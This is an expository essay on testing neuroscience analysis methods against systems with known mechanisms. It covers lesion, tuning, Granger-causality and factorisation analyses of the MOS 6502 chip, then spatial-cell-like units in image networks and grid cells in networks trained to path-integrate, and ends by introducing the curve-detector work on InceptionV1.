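In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early processor that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and was almost identical to the chip in Atari's video game console. Neuroscientists were then planning to record from enormous numbers of neurons at once. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that researchers could not test their analysis methods without such data, and could not tell whether the data would be useful without tested methods. The chip gave them both the data and the right answers to check the methods against.

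A group of enthusiasts, the Visual6502 team, had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 main transistors. A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one of them determines whether current can flow between the other two. A simulator can use the traced connections to calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three "behaviours" of an animal.

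Engineers understand this chip at every scale. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold eight binary digits each. The decoder then sends signals that connect these registers to the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the numbers. The result goes back to a register or out to memory. The unit's adder consists of smaller adders, one for each binary digit. Each of those is made of logic gates, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

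Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy. Jonas and Kording used it as their standard and asked how close each method would bring someone to it.

### The wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording started with a complete wiring diagram of the chip, which neuroscientists would love to have for a human brain. They applied a method from their earlier work to the part of the chip that contains three registers. The method sorts transistors into types by what they connect to and how far away those connections are. One type turned out to store digits in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled when the registers could use a shared set of data lines.

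These transistors are all physically the same, so a neuroscientist who took the groups for different kinds of cell would be wrong. The groups do partly match the transistors' roles in the circuit, though. Jonas and Kording may be too hard on this result, since knowing which transistors are inverters is a step towards finding the gates. Still, the method only produced the groups, and they could call one of them "inverters" because they already knew what an inverter was.

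The diagram was also complete enough for a simulator built from it to run the games. The simulator predicts the chip's behavior well enough to meet the standard that Carandini and colleagues set for the early visual system, but someone could run it without learning that the chip contains an adder.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time. They forced each transistor's input high, which left it permanently switched on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

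| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off.)

The 186 transistors are easy to overinterpret because damage to some of them stops Donkey Kong but leaves the other two games running. In an interview quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas joked that a neuroscientist would call these the "Donkey Kong transistors" and say they were responsible for Mario's urge to fight the ape.

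The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Its designers built it to run any program, and each transistor does a small job, for example inside an adder. Such a part can still appear to belong to one game. Suppose a damaged transistor stops the adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The adder still gets 3 + 4 right, because 0011 + 0100 = 0111 requires no carrying. For 9 + 8 it should give 10001, which is 17, but it loses the carried digit and gives 00001, which is 1. A game that needs this carry while starting up will fail, and a game that doesn't will start normally. The experimenter would have learned something about which sums the games do. If Donkey Kong were the only one of three games to need the carry, the transistor would look like a "Donkey Kong transistor" until the experimenter tested a fourth game that also needed it.

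Damaging the transistor does provide causal evidence that Donkey Kong cannot start when that transistor is stuck on. But it is a mistake to infer from this that the transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording tested only whether each game still drew its first frame with a transistor stuck on. Some of the 1,565 transistors with no effect may be needed later in a game, and others may already be on throughout start-up, so forcing them on changes nothing. The 1,560 that stopped every game are also a mixture, and could include parts of the clock, the decoder and the adder. Failures in these parts look the same in this test because they all leave the screen blank.

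### Transistors tuned to brightness

To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. For each pixel the console drew, they recorded the brightness and counted a transistor's spikes over the preceding 100 time steps, then plotted the average count against brightness. They used Space Invaders, whose pixels were spread most evenly over the available brightness levels. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some of these had a single peak, like the cells in a textbook, and others had more complicated curves.

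Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suggest that the tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. A program does different work when setting up than when drawing, and the screen tends to look different in the two stages.

As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose a transistor spikes 10 times per 100 steps during set-up and 40 times per 100 steps during drawing, whatever is on the screen. During set-up, 90 pixels are dark and 10 are bright, and during drawing, 30 are dark and 70 are bright.

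| Stage | Average spikes before a dark pixel | Average spikes before a bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 10 | 10 |
| Drawing | 40 | 40 |
| Both stages together | 17.5 | 36.3 |

The upper rows show that the transistor's activity does not depend on pixel brightness. The bottom row suggests that it does only because most of the bright pixels appear when the transistor is active for another reason. Recording for longer would make the bottom row more precise but no more informative. Comparing dark and bright pixels within the same stage would correct the error, but the experimenter has to suspect that the stages exist. Jonas and Kording did not report this comparison, so their explanation of the tuning is still a reasonable guess.

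### Correlations and rhythms

Jonas and Kording next looked at 64 transistors together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. The transistors did not work independently, even though most pairs were correlated very weakly or not at all. When Jonas and Kording shuffled the data to remove any connection between transistors, the distribution of how many were active at once was very different.

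Both findings can be true because small correlations add up. If N transistors each have variance v, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number active is

Nv × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 64 transistors and a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the bracket equals 4.15, so the variance of the total is about four times what it would be if the transistors were independent. An experimenter who looked at any single pair might dismiss a correlation that small as noise.

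Neuroscientists had found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong overall coordination in groups of neurons, and had hoped it would reveal how neurons interact. Transistors interact much more simply but produce very similar statistics, so the pattern cannot be a sign of anything special to neurons.

The local field potential is a slower signal that an electrode picks up from many cells around it. To imitate it, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The averaged signals looked much like brain recordings. Different regions of the chip had different rhythms, and the signal's power fell off with frequency roughly as a power law. Some researchers interpret a power law in brains as evidence of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself near a tipping point. As far as anyone knows,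 the chip is nowhere near such a tipping point, and its regional rhythms are by-products of running a program.

This result surprised Jonas and Kording, who had expected much sharper peaks from a machine that runs on a clock. It gives neuroscientists a good reason not to infer criticality from a power law alone. It doesn't show that brain rhythms are by-products too, because brains may use rhythms in ways that the chip does not.

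### Arrows between regions

Granger causality is a method for finding out which parts of a system influence which others. It compares two predictions of a signal y:

1. a prediction from y's own past values;
2. a prediction from y's own past and the past of another signal, x.

If adding x makes the prediction of y reliably better, researchers say x "Granger-causes" y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other regions they recorded. They applied it to the averaged signals from five regions of the chip: two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic), and the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero).

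| Result of the analysis | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | It does |
| The decoder affects the registers | It does, by switching them on and off |
| The registers affect the accumulator | They do |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't affect the registers in Pitfall | It does |

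Three of the five results are correct, but someone without the right-hand column could not tell which three, and might build a theory on the other two, perhaps that Donkey Kong needs the halves of the decoder to cooperate. The word "causality" also overstates what the method measures, which is whether one signal helps predict another. A signal can do that without affecting the other, for instance if a third part drives both with different delays.

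Biologists had already found a similar error when applying Granger causality to a real nervous system. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes work by Tilman Kispersky and colleagues on a small circuit in the crab that drives the filtering of food and whose connections are well known. The analysis indicated a connection between two types of cell that do not communicate directly.

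Kispersky and colleagues used a computer model of the circuit to find out why. The method identified the connections correctly when the model's cells fired irregularly, but reported the false connection when they fired in their natural rhythm. In a steady rhythm, one type of cell always fires after the other, so the earlier cell's activity predicts the later cell's whether or not they are connected. A processor's clock may cause the same error.

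### Six components from 3,510 transistors

Finally, Jonas and Kording used the activity of every transistor at once. They put it in a large table, X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and used a method called non-negative matrix factorisation to write the table approximately as a product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

The table H contains a few time courses, called components, and W gives the amount of each component in each transistor's activity. None of the numbers can be negative, so the method can build up a transistor's activity only by adding components. Jonas and Kording tried different numbers of components and chose six because those results were the easiest to interpret.

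They compared the six components with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the read-write signal, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

These discoveries are correct. The chip does use a two-phase clock and would stop working without it. It uses all three signals constantly, but knowing about them doesn't explain how it adds two numbers.

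Jonas and Kording also had a list of the signals that matter, whereas a neuroscientist studying a brain would have to guess what belongs on such a list. This let them compare six components with 25 signals and display the clearest of the 150 possible matches.

### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people in the audience said they had thought of the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* also quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who had helped build the shape-from-shading network, calling the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are variable, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change whenever they learn. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, whereas a small team of engineers designed the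 6502.

Jonas and Kording accept these differences but think most of them should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and never rewires itself, and researchers can run any experiment on it. Lazebnik had likewise argued from his radio example that a method that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

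That is a good reply to the points about randomness and redundancy, which give neuroscientists more work, but it is incomplete because a method can depend on a feature that brains have and chips lack. For example, neighbouring cells in a cat's visual cortex tend to prefer similar orientations, so averaging over a small patch preserves some information about orientation. If neighbouring transistors do unrelated jobs, averaging them destroys the information. Jonas and Kording answer that the specialisation of brain areas is also only a rough approximation, and that even V1 contains very different cells side by side. Their evidence gives reason to doubt these methods in general, but each method's record in brains has to be judged separately.

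Sejnowski's objection about software is harder to answer. A processor can run many different programs, but in a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". SelfAwarePatterns argues that damaging transistors to study Donkey Kong therefore confuses the hardware level with the software level. Injuries to particular brain regions often cause particular losses, but damage to the chip did not. A better experiment would test how damage to the 6502 affects general abilities such as adding, comparing and storing numbers.

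One reader, commenting on that article, makes the point with an artificial network that recognises cats. Deleting a unit from the network would imitate the loss of a neuron. Deleting a transistor from the computer that runs the network would be more like removing a gene from every neuron, because the computer uses the same transistors to calculate all the units. This limits what the chip can teach people who study artificial networks, since they already work at the level of the program.

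The objection explains why "Donkey Kong transistor" is a bad label, but it relies on knowing that the chip is a general-purpose machine and that addition is one of its basic operations. A neuroscientist studying the 6502 for the first time would know neither. Neuroscientists also have no agreed list of a brain's basic operations, so they may be testing for something at the wrong level. "Recognising faces" could be an operation that a brain area performs, or it could be more like Donkey Kong, which the chip runs by combining many basic operations.

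Critics can also point out that nobody played the games. The simulation was too slow to run them for long, and the hardware for joystick input had not been reconstructed, so the chip mostly ran its start-up routine. Jonas and Kording reply that a joystick would have added only a few switches, and compare this to the simple reaching tasks that dominate research on movement. The comparison is fair, but they also concede that many of the chip's operations would hardly have appeared in such a narrow sample. The narrow sample matters most for the six components, which could only reflect what the chip was doing at the time.

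A more serious weakness is that Jonas and Kording applied each method once and stopped. They describe their approach as the "naïve use" of these tools. A good experimenter who found a transistor tuned to brightness would next try to break the correlation, as motor neuroscientists did by changing the arm's posture or adding weight to the handle. Michael Lewicki, a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, objects that one group's failure is weak evidence of what a whole field could do over decades with specialised tools. Jonas and Kording also didn't try to work out the chip's design from the results. They already knew the design, and judged for themselves that the results fell short of it.

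The study shows that seven common kinds of analysis can each give a neat, publishable-looking result that is false, partly false or irrelevant, in a system where the mistake is easy to see. This casts doubt on any paper that presents such a result as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that a neuroscientist could never understand a microprocessor.

### What would have helped

The most practical improvement Jonas and Kording suggest is to isolate one computation. If the chip had performed the same addition over and over, a damaged transistor that spoiled the answer would probably have belonged to the adder or to something that feeds it. They could have written such a program, but they used whole games because neuroscientists cannot make an animal run custom code. Behaviours that need only one part of a brain are extremely difficult to find.

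They also ask for better theories. Just knowing that processors contain adders would have let them look for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures perform which computations, since the data were about as complete as they could be. But researchers studying the chip could get the right theory from a textbook, whereas neuroscientists have to invent theirs and may search for adders in a brain that has none. Exploratory methods exist largely for cases like this, where the right theory isn't yet known.

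Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, thinks an experimenter could learn a lot about a microprocessor by stimulating its parts. Setting the voltages on a single transistor and measuring the output would soon show that it is a switch. Testing a handful of transistors in the same way would reveal the gates, and testing larger groups would reveal the adder. Each step uses only what the last one established. In the brain, researchers understand the single neuron fairly well, but they don't know which group of neurons to test next, or even whether the brain is made of modules that could be studied this way.

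His zebrafish example had less tidy results. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded from nearly all the neurons in larval fish as they swam against an apparent current, then destroyed small groups of cells whose activity had tracked the swimming. Some of the fish swam less vigorously, as expected. But destroying cells in one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish start swimming more often.

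Researchers also need to decide what counts as a successful explanation. Engineers can check an explanation of the 6502 against its designers' account, but no such account exists for a brain. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes defining reverse engineering in terms of the smallest interventions in a circuit. It also argues that reproducing a circuit's outputs is not enough, because two circuits can compute the same function in different ways. A good account of an adder, for instance, should explain how it handles carrying as well as list correct sums.

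Finally, Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers regularly test new methods for analysing brain data on processors first.

### A second experiment on the same chip

Kording followed this advice himself. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) asked how well a method could identify which transistors affect which others from observation alone.

To find the true effects of transistors on one another, they interfered with each transistor and recorded which others changed during the next half-tick of the clock. They kept only one transistor from each group with identical activity, and repeated the experiment at 320 moments in Donkey Kong. Effects were rare. In the first stretch of the game, one transistor affected the other in only about 300 of 36,000 pairs.

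They then trained an artificial network on pairs of recordings from one half of the chip, each labeled as causal or not, and tested it on pairs from the other half, recorded at other times. The table gives each method's average precision, which is high when the pairs the method ranks as most likely to be causal are causal. A perfect method would score 1, and random guessing would have scored about 0.01 in the first stretch.

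| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Correlation and Granger causality are much better than guessing, but they produce many false positives. Granger causality, which is meant to detect influence, did about as well as plain correlation. The trained network did far better, even on the two games it was not trained on.

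A different score, the area under the ROC curve, would have hidden most of this. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Correlation scored 0.87 in Donkey Kong, and the trained network scored 0.97. When nearly all pairs are unrelated, a method can score well and still be wrong about most of the pairs it picks out as related.

The interference experiments also showed that a transistor's influence changes from moment to moment. Transistor 452 affected a large part of the chip at one point in the game and almost nothing at another. Transistor 134 affected no other transistor when Wang and Kording tested it, although it had wires leading to others. So a complete wiring diagram shows which influences are possible, but not which are active at a given time. Wang and Kording suspect that the console's separate graphics chip partly causes these changes. It interacts with the processor,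 but they did not record it, so it can act as a hidden common cause.

This is progress on one of the problems from 2017, but the trained network produces only a list of arrows, and someone would still have to find the adder among them. Training also required thousands of correct answers from the same chip. Neuroscientists would have to get such answers by stimulating many neurons or from simulations. Wang and Kording tried the second option with simulated brain scans. Networks trained on a few of the simulations usually scored far above the standard methods, but they did less well on some simulations whose activity followed different patterns from those in training. A neuroscientist who trained a network this way would not know beforehand how well it would do on a real brain.

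## Place cells in image-recognition networks

Jonas and Kording knew how the chip worked, so they could tell that its brightness-tuned transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. Nobody understands the brain well enough to check place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, in the same way. But researchers can look for the same kind of tuning in an artificial network that nobody built or trained to navigate. If they find it there, tuning alone can't show that a brain cell's function is to represent places.

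### Cells tuned to space

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, while rats moved around. Some cells fired only when the rat was in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists later found other spatial cells in the hippocampus and nearby areas, and named each type after what its firing correlated with.

| Cell type | Early report | Fires when | Proposed role |
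|---|---|---|---|
| Place cell | O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971 | The animal is in one part of a room | A map of places, or memories of events there |
| Head-direction cell | Taube and colleagues, 1990 | The head points a certain way | A compass |
| Grid cell | Hafting and colleagues, 2005 | The animal is at any point of a repeating triangular lattice | Tracking position from the animal's own movements |
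| Border cell | Solstad and colleagues, 2008 | The animal is near a wall or edge | Fixing the map to the room's boundaries |

Path integration is tracking position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a dark room. Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering place cells and grid cells.

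To classify a cell, experimenters divide the floor into small squares and average the cell's firing in each one. The resulting rate map is a tuning curve for two position variables. In *Grid cells and cortical representation*, Moser, Roudi and colleagues (2014) define a place cell as a hippocampal neuron that typically has one spatial receptive field in a given environment, with no discernible relationship between its firing in different environments. This operational definition leaves out what the animal uses the cell for.

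### A virtual room

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, built a virtual laboratory with a square area where a simulated animal could move among 289 locations in a 17-by-17 grid. At each location the animal looked in 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, which gave 6,936 pictures.

Luo and colleagues put these pictures through three well-known networks for recognising objects in photographs. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The third is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them. The networks received no information about the animal's speed, its heading or the order of the pictures. They also tested untrained versions of the networks, with random weights.

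For each layer, they kept the network's weights fixed and trained a linear readout to predict the animal's two coordinates, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. In the main comparison, they trained the readout on views from 30% of the locations, about 87 of them, and tested it on views from other locations. Predictions from every network, including the untrained ones, were much better than guessing at random or always guessing the middle of the range. The untrained VGG-16 did not do as well as the trained one.

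They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience and from earlier work on artificial networks:

- For place units, they looked for fields that covered at least 10 pixels of the rate map and at most half of the area.
- For head-direction units, they drew an arrow for each of the 24 directions, with a length equal to the unit's average activation in that direction, and averaged the arrows. If a unit responds equally in all directions, the arrows cancel out.
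- For border units, they compared the average activation near each wall with the average in the centre, and required a score above 0.5 for at least one wall.

Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in both early and late layers. Most had mixed selectivity, often for place and direction together. The untrained networks also contained such units. The mix of cell types in a layer had no clear relationship to how well the readout worked for that layer.

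### Why random weights can produce a place cell

Views from neighbouring locations look alike, so any weighted sum of their pixels tends to change gradually as the animal moves. Suppose a unit with random weights computes sums of −3, −1, 2, 4, 1, −2 and −4 at seven points along a line across the room. The unit sets negative sums to zero, so its activations are 0, 0, 2, 4, 1, 0 and 0. It therefore has a single place field near the middle of the line without any training.

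Something similar may happen in real brains. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (2025) describes a model that takes a random, smoothly varying function of position and keeps only the parts above a threshold. The model matched the arrangement and shapes of place fields in bats and rodents, in one, two and three dimensions. This suggests that the connections into CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells, are mostly random. Even if they are, later brain areas could still learn to read the animal's position from the place cells.

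### Removing the most spatial units

Luo and colleagues next tested whether the readout depended on the units that looked most like spatial cells. They ranked the units by measures such as the strength and number of their place fields, removed a growing share from the top of the ranking, and trained a new readout on the rest. Even with a large share removed, the new readout predicted position almost as well as before. Removing the same number of units at random had much the same effect. The results were the same for readouts of heading and distance from the wall.

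They also ranked units by the size of their weights in the original readout. Removing the top-ranked units did more damage, although the remaining units still carried some information about position. The most useful units were therefore not simply the ones that best fitted the names.

This test shows that information about position is spread widely across the network. It doesn't test whether the network itself uses place units. The network's task is to name objects, and Luo and colleagues removed units only from the readout's input. They also trained a new readout after each removal, which could compensate for the missing units. An animal that loses its place cells may not be able to relearn so easily.

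Luo and colleagues point to similar findings in animals. For instance, damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas does not consistently impair navigation, and cells that fit none of the standard types also carry information about location.

### What an untrained network rules out

A random-network control repeats the same analysis on an untrained network. If 30% of the units in a trained network pass a test for place cells, and 28% pass in a copy with random weights, training can account for very little of the finding. If only 3% pass in the random copy, training probably matters a great deal. Finding a few examples in each network isn't enough, because the comparison depends on how many units pass and how strongly tuned they are.

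The control in Luo and colleagues' study shows that finding units that meet these criteria is not enough evidence that a system has learned about space or exists to navigate, though this inference is common. Successful decoding of position is not enough evidence either.

But the control doesn't show whether real place cells are more sharply tuned or more reliable than the units in a random network, or whether the rest of the brain uses place cells' output. A cell can get its tuning by chance and still become essential once other cells have learned to use its output.

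Even an untrained network has an architecture, and the pictures it receives already contain plenty of information about where the animal is. Random weights mix this information up without destroying it. Luo and colleagues compared their readouts only with guesses that ignored the pictures, so it is hard to tell how much the networks contributed. Training a readout directly on the pixels would have helped.

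### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the study with three reviews and an assessment that called the findings "important" but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that many spatial cells in rodents keep firing in the dark. A network that only receives images cannot tell one dark location from another, so its place units would stop responding to location. The rodent cells' activity in the dark is strong evidence that real place cells need more than the kind of visual processing these networks do.

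Another reviewer argued that the units were poor matches for real cells. Place units that ignored the direction of view were a small minority, and the examples were much more weakly tuned than place cells in the brain. Some head-direction units also varied a lot with location, suggesting that they responded to particular things in the room. Real head-direction cells mostly don't respond this way. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark, their preferred directions rotate together, even in cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. The border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, whereas many real border cells respond whichever way the animal faces.

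The same reviewer objected that decoding a position is not navigation. To show that spatial units are unimportant for navigation, researchers would need to remove them from a network that can find its way to goals, then test whether it still can.

The study also left out causal evidence from animals. The reviewer cites a 2015 experiment in which Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in sleeping mice whenever a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the mice went to the place where that cell normally fired. This is much better evidence that place cell activity can guide behaviour than a rate map is. But the experiment didn't compare place cells with cells that lack a clear label, so it doesn't show that place cells matter more.

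Finally, the reviewer questioned whether there was any mistake to correct, because "place cell" describes what a cell's firing correlates with, not its purpose. Researchers who use the term disagree about whether the cells support memory, navigation or both. This is a fair defence of the word, but Luo and colleagues' criticism still applies to anyone who takes the label as an explanation of how animals know where they are.

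In their published reply, Luo and colleagues said they meant their networks as a null hypothesis for researchers to rule out before claiming a special role for a new cell type, not as a model of the brain. That is reasonable and answers the complaint that the networks fail to reproduce every experiment. But it doesn't justify the paper's stronger conclusion that intuitive cell types should be "relegated to history". To support that conclusion, they would need to show that real cells do no better than the units in their networks, and they had not compared those units with recordings from animals.

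They planned to blur the pictures to imitate a rodent's eyesight, to vary the room, and to test whether the units change their firing between environments as place cells do. No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Grid cells in networks trained to track position

One reviewer asked why the study had left out grid cells, which are harder to explain as a by-product of vision. Since 2018, researchers have argued about other artificial networks that do contain grid-like units.

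In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate its location, mainly from signals about its own movement. Some units developed roughly hexagonal rate maps. The researchers then connected the network to a system that guided simulated agents through mazes. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reported that agents with grid units did far better than agents without them and took a shortcut when a closed door opened. Banino and colleagues took this as support for theories that grid cells let an animal calculate a direct route to a goal.

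To measure how grid-like a unit is, researchers compare its rate map with shifted copies of itself, then rotate the resulting pattern and check whether it still matches. A triangular lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30 or 90. The grid score measures this difference, but it can mislead. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) report in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that Ben Sorscher and colleagues could not distinguish the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network from smoothed random noise.

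Sorscher's group thought that path integration explains grid cells. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found clearer hexagonal grids in networks they trained to path-integrate with non-negative activations.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks to see how general such results are. Each network received the velocities along a path through a square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to output the current position. Most were accurate to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit with a high enough grid score to count. The search was also biased towards finding grids, because it concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

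Whether grids appeared depended mainly on the format of a network's position output. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose outputs imitated place cells as simple bumps, each most active at one location. Grids appeared when each bump had an inhibitory ring around it, like the surround that Kuffler found in the retina, but only for some widths and strengths of the ring. Real place cells don't have this ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs more realistic by giving them several fields of different sizes, the networks still tracked position well but the grids disappeared.

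### How the targets determine the grid

Some mathematics explains why the inhibitory ring matters. In Sorscher's theory, training amplifies whichever repeating pattern is strongest in the outputs the network has to produce. Along one dimension, the strength of a wave in a bump with a surround is

S(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

Here σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the bump and the surround, α_E and α_I are their heights, and the wave repeats every 2π/k. In the invented example below, the bump's width is 10 centimetres, and the surround is twice as wide and half as high. The strengths are relative to the strongest wave in the plain bump.

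| Distance between repeats | Plain bump | Bump with surround |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 126 cm | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 63 cm | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 42 cm | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 31 cm | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a plain bump, uniform activity is strongest, so training does not favour a repeating pattern. Adding a surround cancels the uniform part and leaves a peak at a spacing of about 65 centimetres. On a flat floor, waves with the same spacing in three directions can add up to a triangular lattice. Doubling the widths of both the bump and the surround doubles the spacing.

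Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the bump set the spacing of the grid. The spacing therefore follows from the programmer's choice of width and is not a prediction about the brain. Almost all their networks also developed only one module, whereas an animal has several, with spacings that differ by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

Small details also mattered. Earlier papers had described the bump and surround as having equal heights, but their code used a different formula. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried the published description, it did not produce grids. In a dense search of settings that should have worked in theory, one of 1,086 runs did as well as the formula in the code. Two other runs with the same settings as that one, but different random starting points, did badly.

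Other studies suggest that grids don't require path integration. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reports grid-like units in a network that navigated by sight and had no memory, so it could not add up its movements. The lattices were hexagonal when the learning rate was low and each change to the weights was strictly limited, but square ones began to appear when the learning rate was high.

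Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network of 2,048 units to predict what an animal would sense next, without giving it targets based on place cells. The network developed 307 place-like units and, with a grid-score threshold of 0.3, 58 grid-like units. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the number of grid-like units to 542. Grid-like units still appeared when the network received no signal about movement, but there were only three when Wang and colleagues dropped the rule that each unit must either excite or inhibit all the units it connects to. A claim that a network "has grid cells" therefore means little without the threshold and the training conditions.

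### The case for path integration

In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) defend the view that grid cells perform path integration. All the cells in a module have the same hexagonal lattice, shifted by different amounts. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this is more revealing than a single cell's rate map, which they consider the wrong thing to explain.

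An invented one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Module A has five cells, which fire one at a time in a fixed order as an animal moves, repeating every five steps. Module B has seven cells and repeats every seven steps. At position 16, cells A1 and B2 are active. One step forward switches A1 to A2 and B2 to B3 wherever the animal is, so a network needs only one simple rule per module to update the animal's encoded position. Together, the 12 cells distinguish 35 positions, whereas 12 place cells with one field each would distinguish only 12.

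Shifted copies of one lattice would be a poor choice if the only goal were to represent position accurately with few cells. Two points at the same place within the lattice's repeating pattern produce the same response in every cell of a module. Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes under different requirements when neurons are scarce. A nonlinear readout, unlike a linear one, can respond to combinations of cells.

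| Requirement | Code suited to a linear readout | Code suited to a nonlinear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position | Place cells with one field | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| Represent position and path-integrate | One grid module | Several grid modules |

Ordinary place cells were best in every case when there were plenty of neurons. Models without path integration can produce hexagonal maps, but the lattices of different cells don't line up. Spacing and orientation shared across a whole group of cells are much harder to dismiss as a by-product of smoothing, because independent noise in each unit would not produce them.

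Dorrell and Whittington do not find Schaeffer's results very damaging, because they think a theory that works only for some settings is correct within that range. A reviewer of their article objected that if researchers adjust a network until grids appear, they can't also use the grids as strong evidence that they have found the right function. This objection seems right for the inhibitory ring, which has no counterpart in real place cells. It is weaker for the rule that activations can't be negative, since firing rates can't be negative either. Schaeffer and other colleagues have since obtained several modules by training a network to keep different positions distinguishable and preserve short distances between them.

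The evidence from animals is also less certain than Dorrell and Whittington first suggested. Their strongest evidence is a 2018 experiment by Mariana Gil and colleagues, who removed a type of receptor from areas near the mouse hippocampus. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. The reviewers thought other explanations were possible, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their claims. The connections between cells give their account more support. Models of path integration predict that cells tuned to both a grid and a direction of movement should excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction, and recordings of spike timing fit this prediction.

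Standard networks trained to path-integrate seem to work differently. According to Dorrell and Whittington, two groups found that units with striped rate maps tracked position in such networks, and that the networks could path-integrate without their grid units. The mice with disrupted grid cells, by contrast, got worse at path integration. Another group explained that each set of striped units in the networks tracks movement in one direction, and that the rest of the training objective then combines the stripes into grids.

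## Curve detectors in an image-recognition network

Every weight in an artificial network is available, so researchers can trace how the network produces a unit's activity and what later layers do with it, neither of which a rate map shows. Between 2018 and 2021, a group at OpenAI did this for a few units that respond to curved lines in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. The group studied these units much as Hubel and Wiesel had studied orientation in the cat's cortex.

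Olah, Cammarata and colleagues chose curves deliberately. As they explained in *Zoom In* (2020), most researchers accepted that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of units for ears, cars or faces. Curve detectors fall between these cases. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the input. In mid-2018 Olah noticed that the curve units formed a family and began making early versions of their tuning curves.

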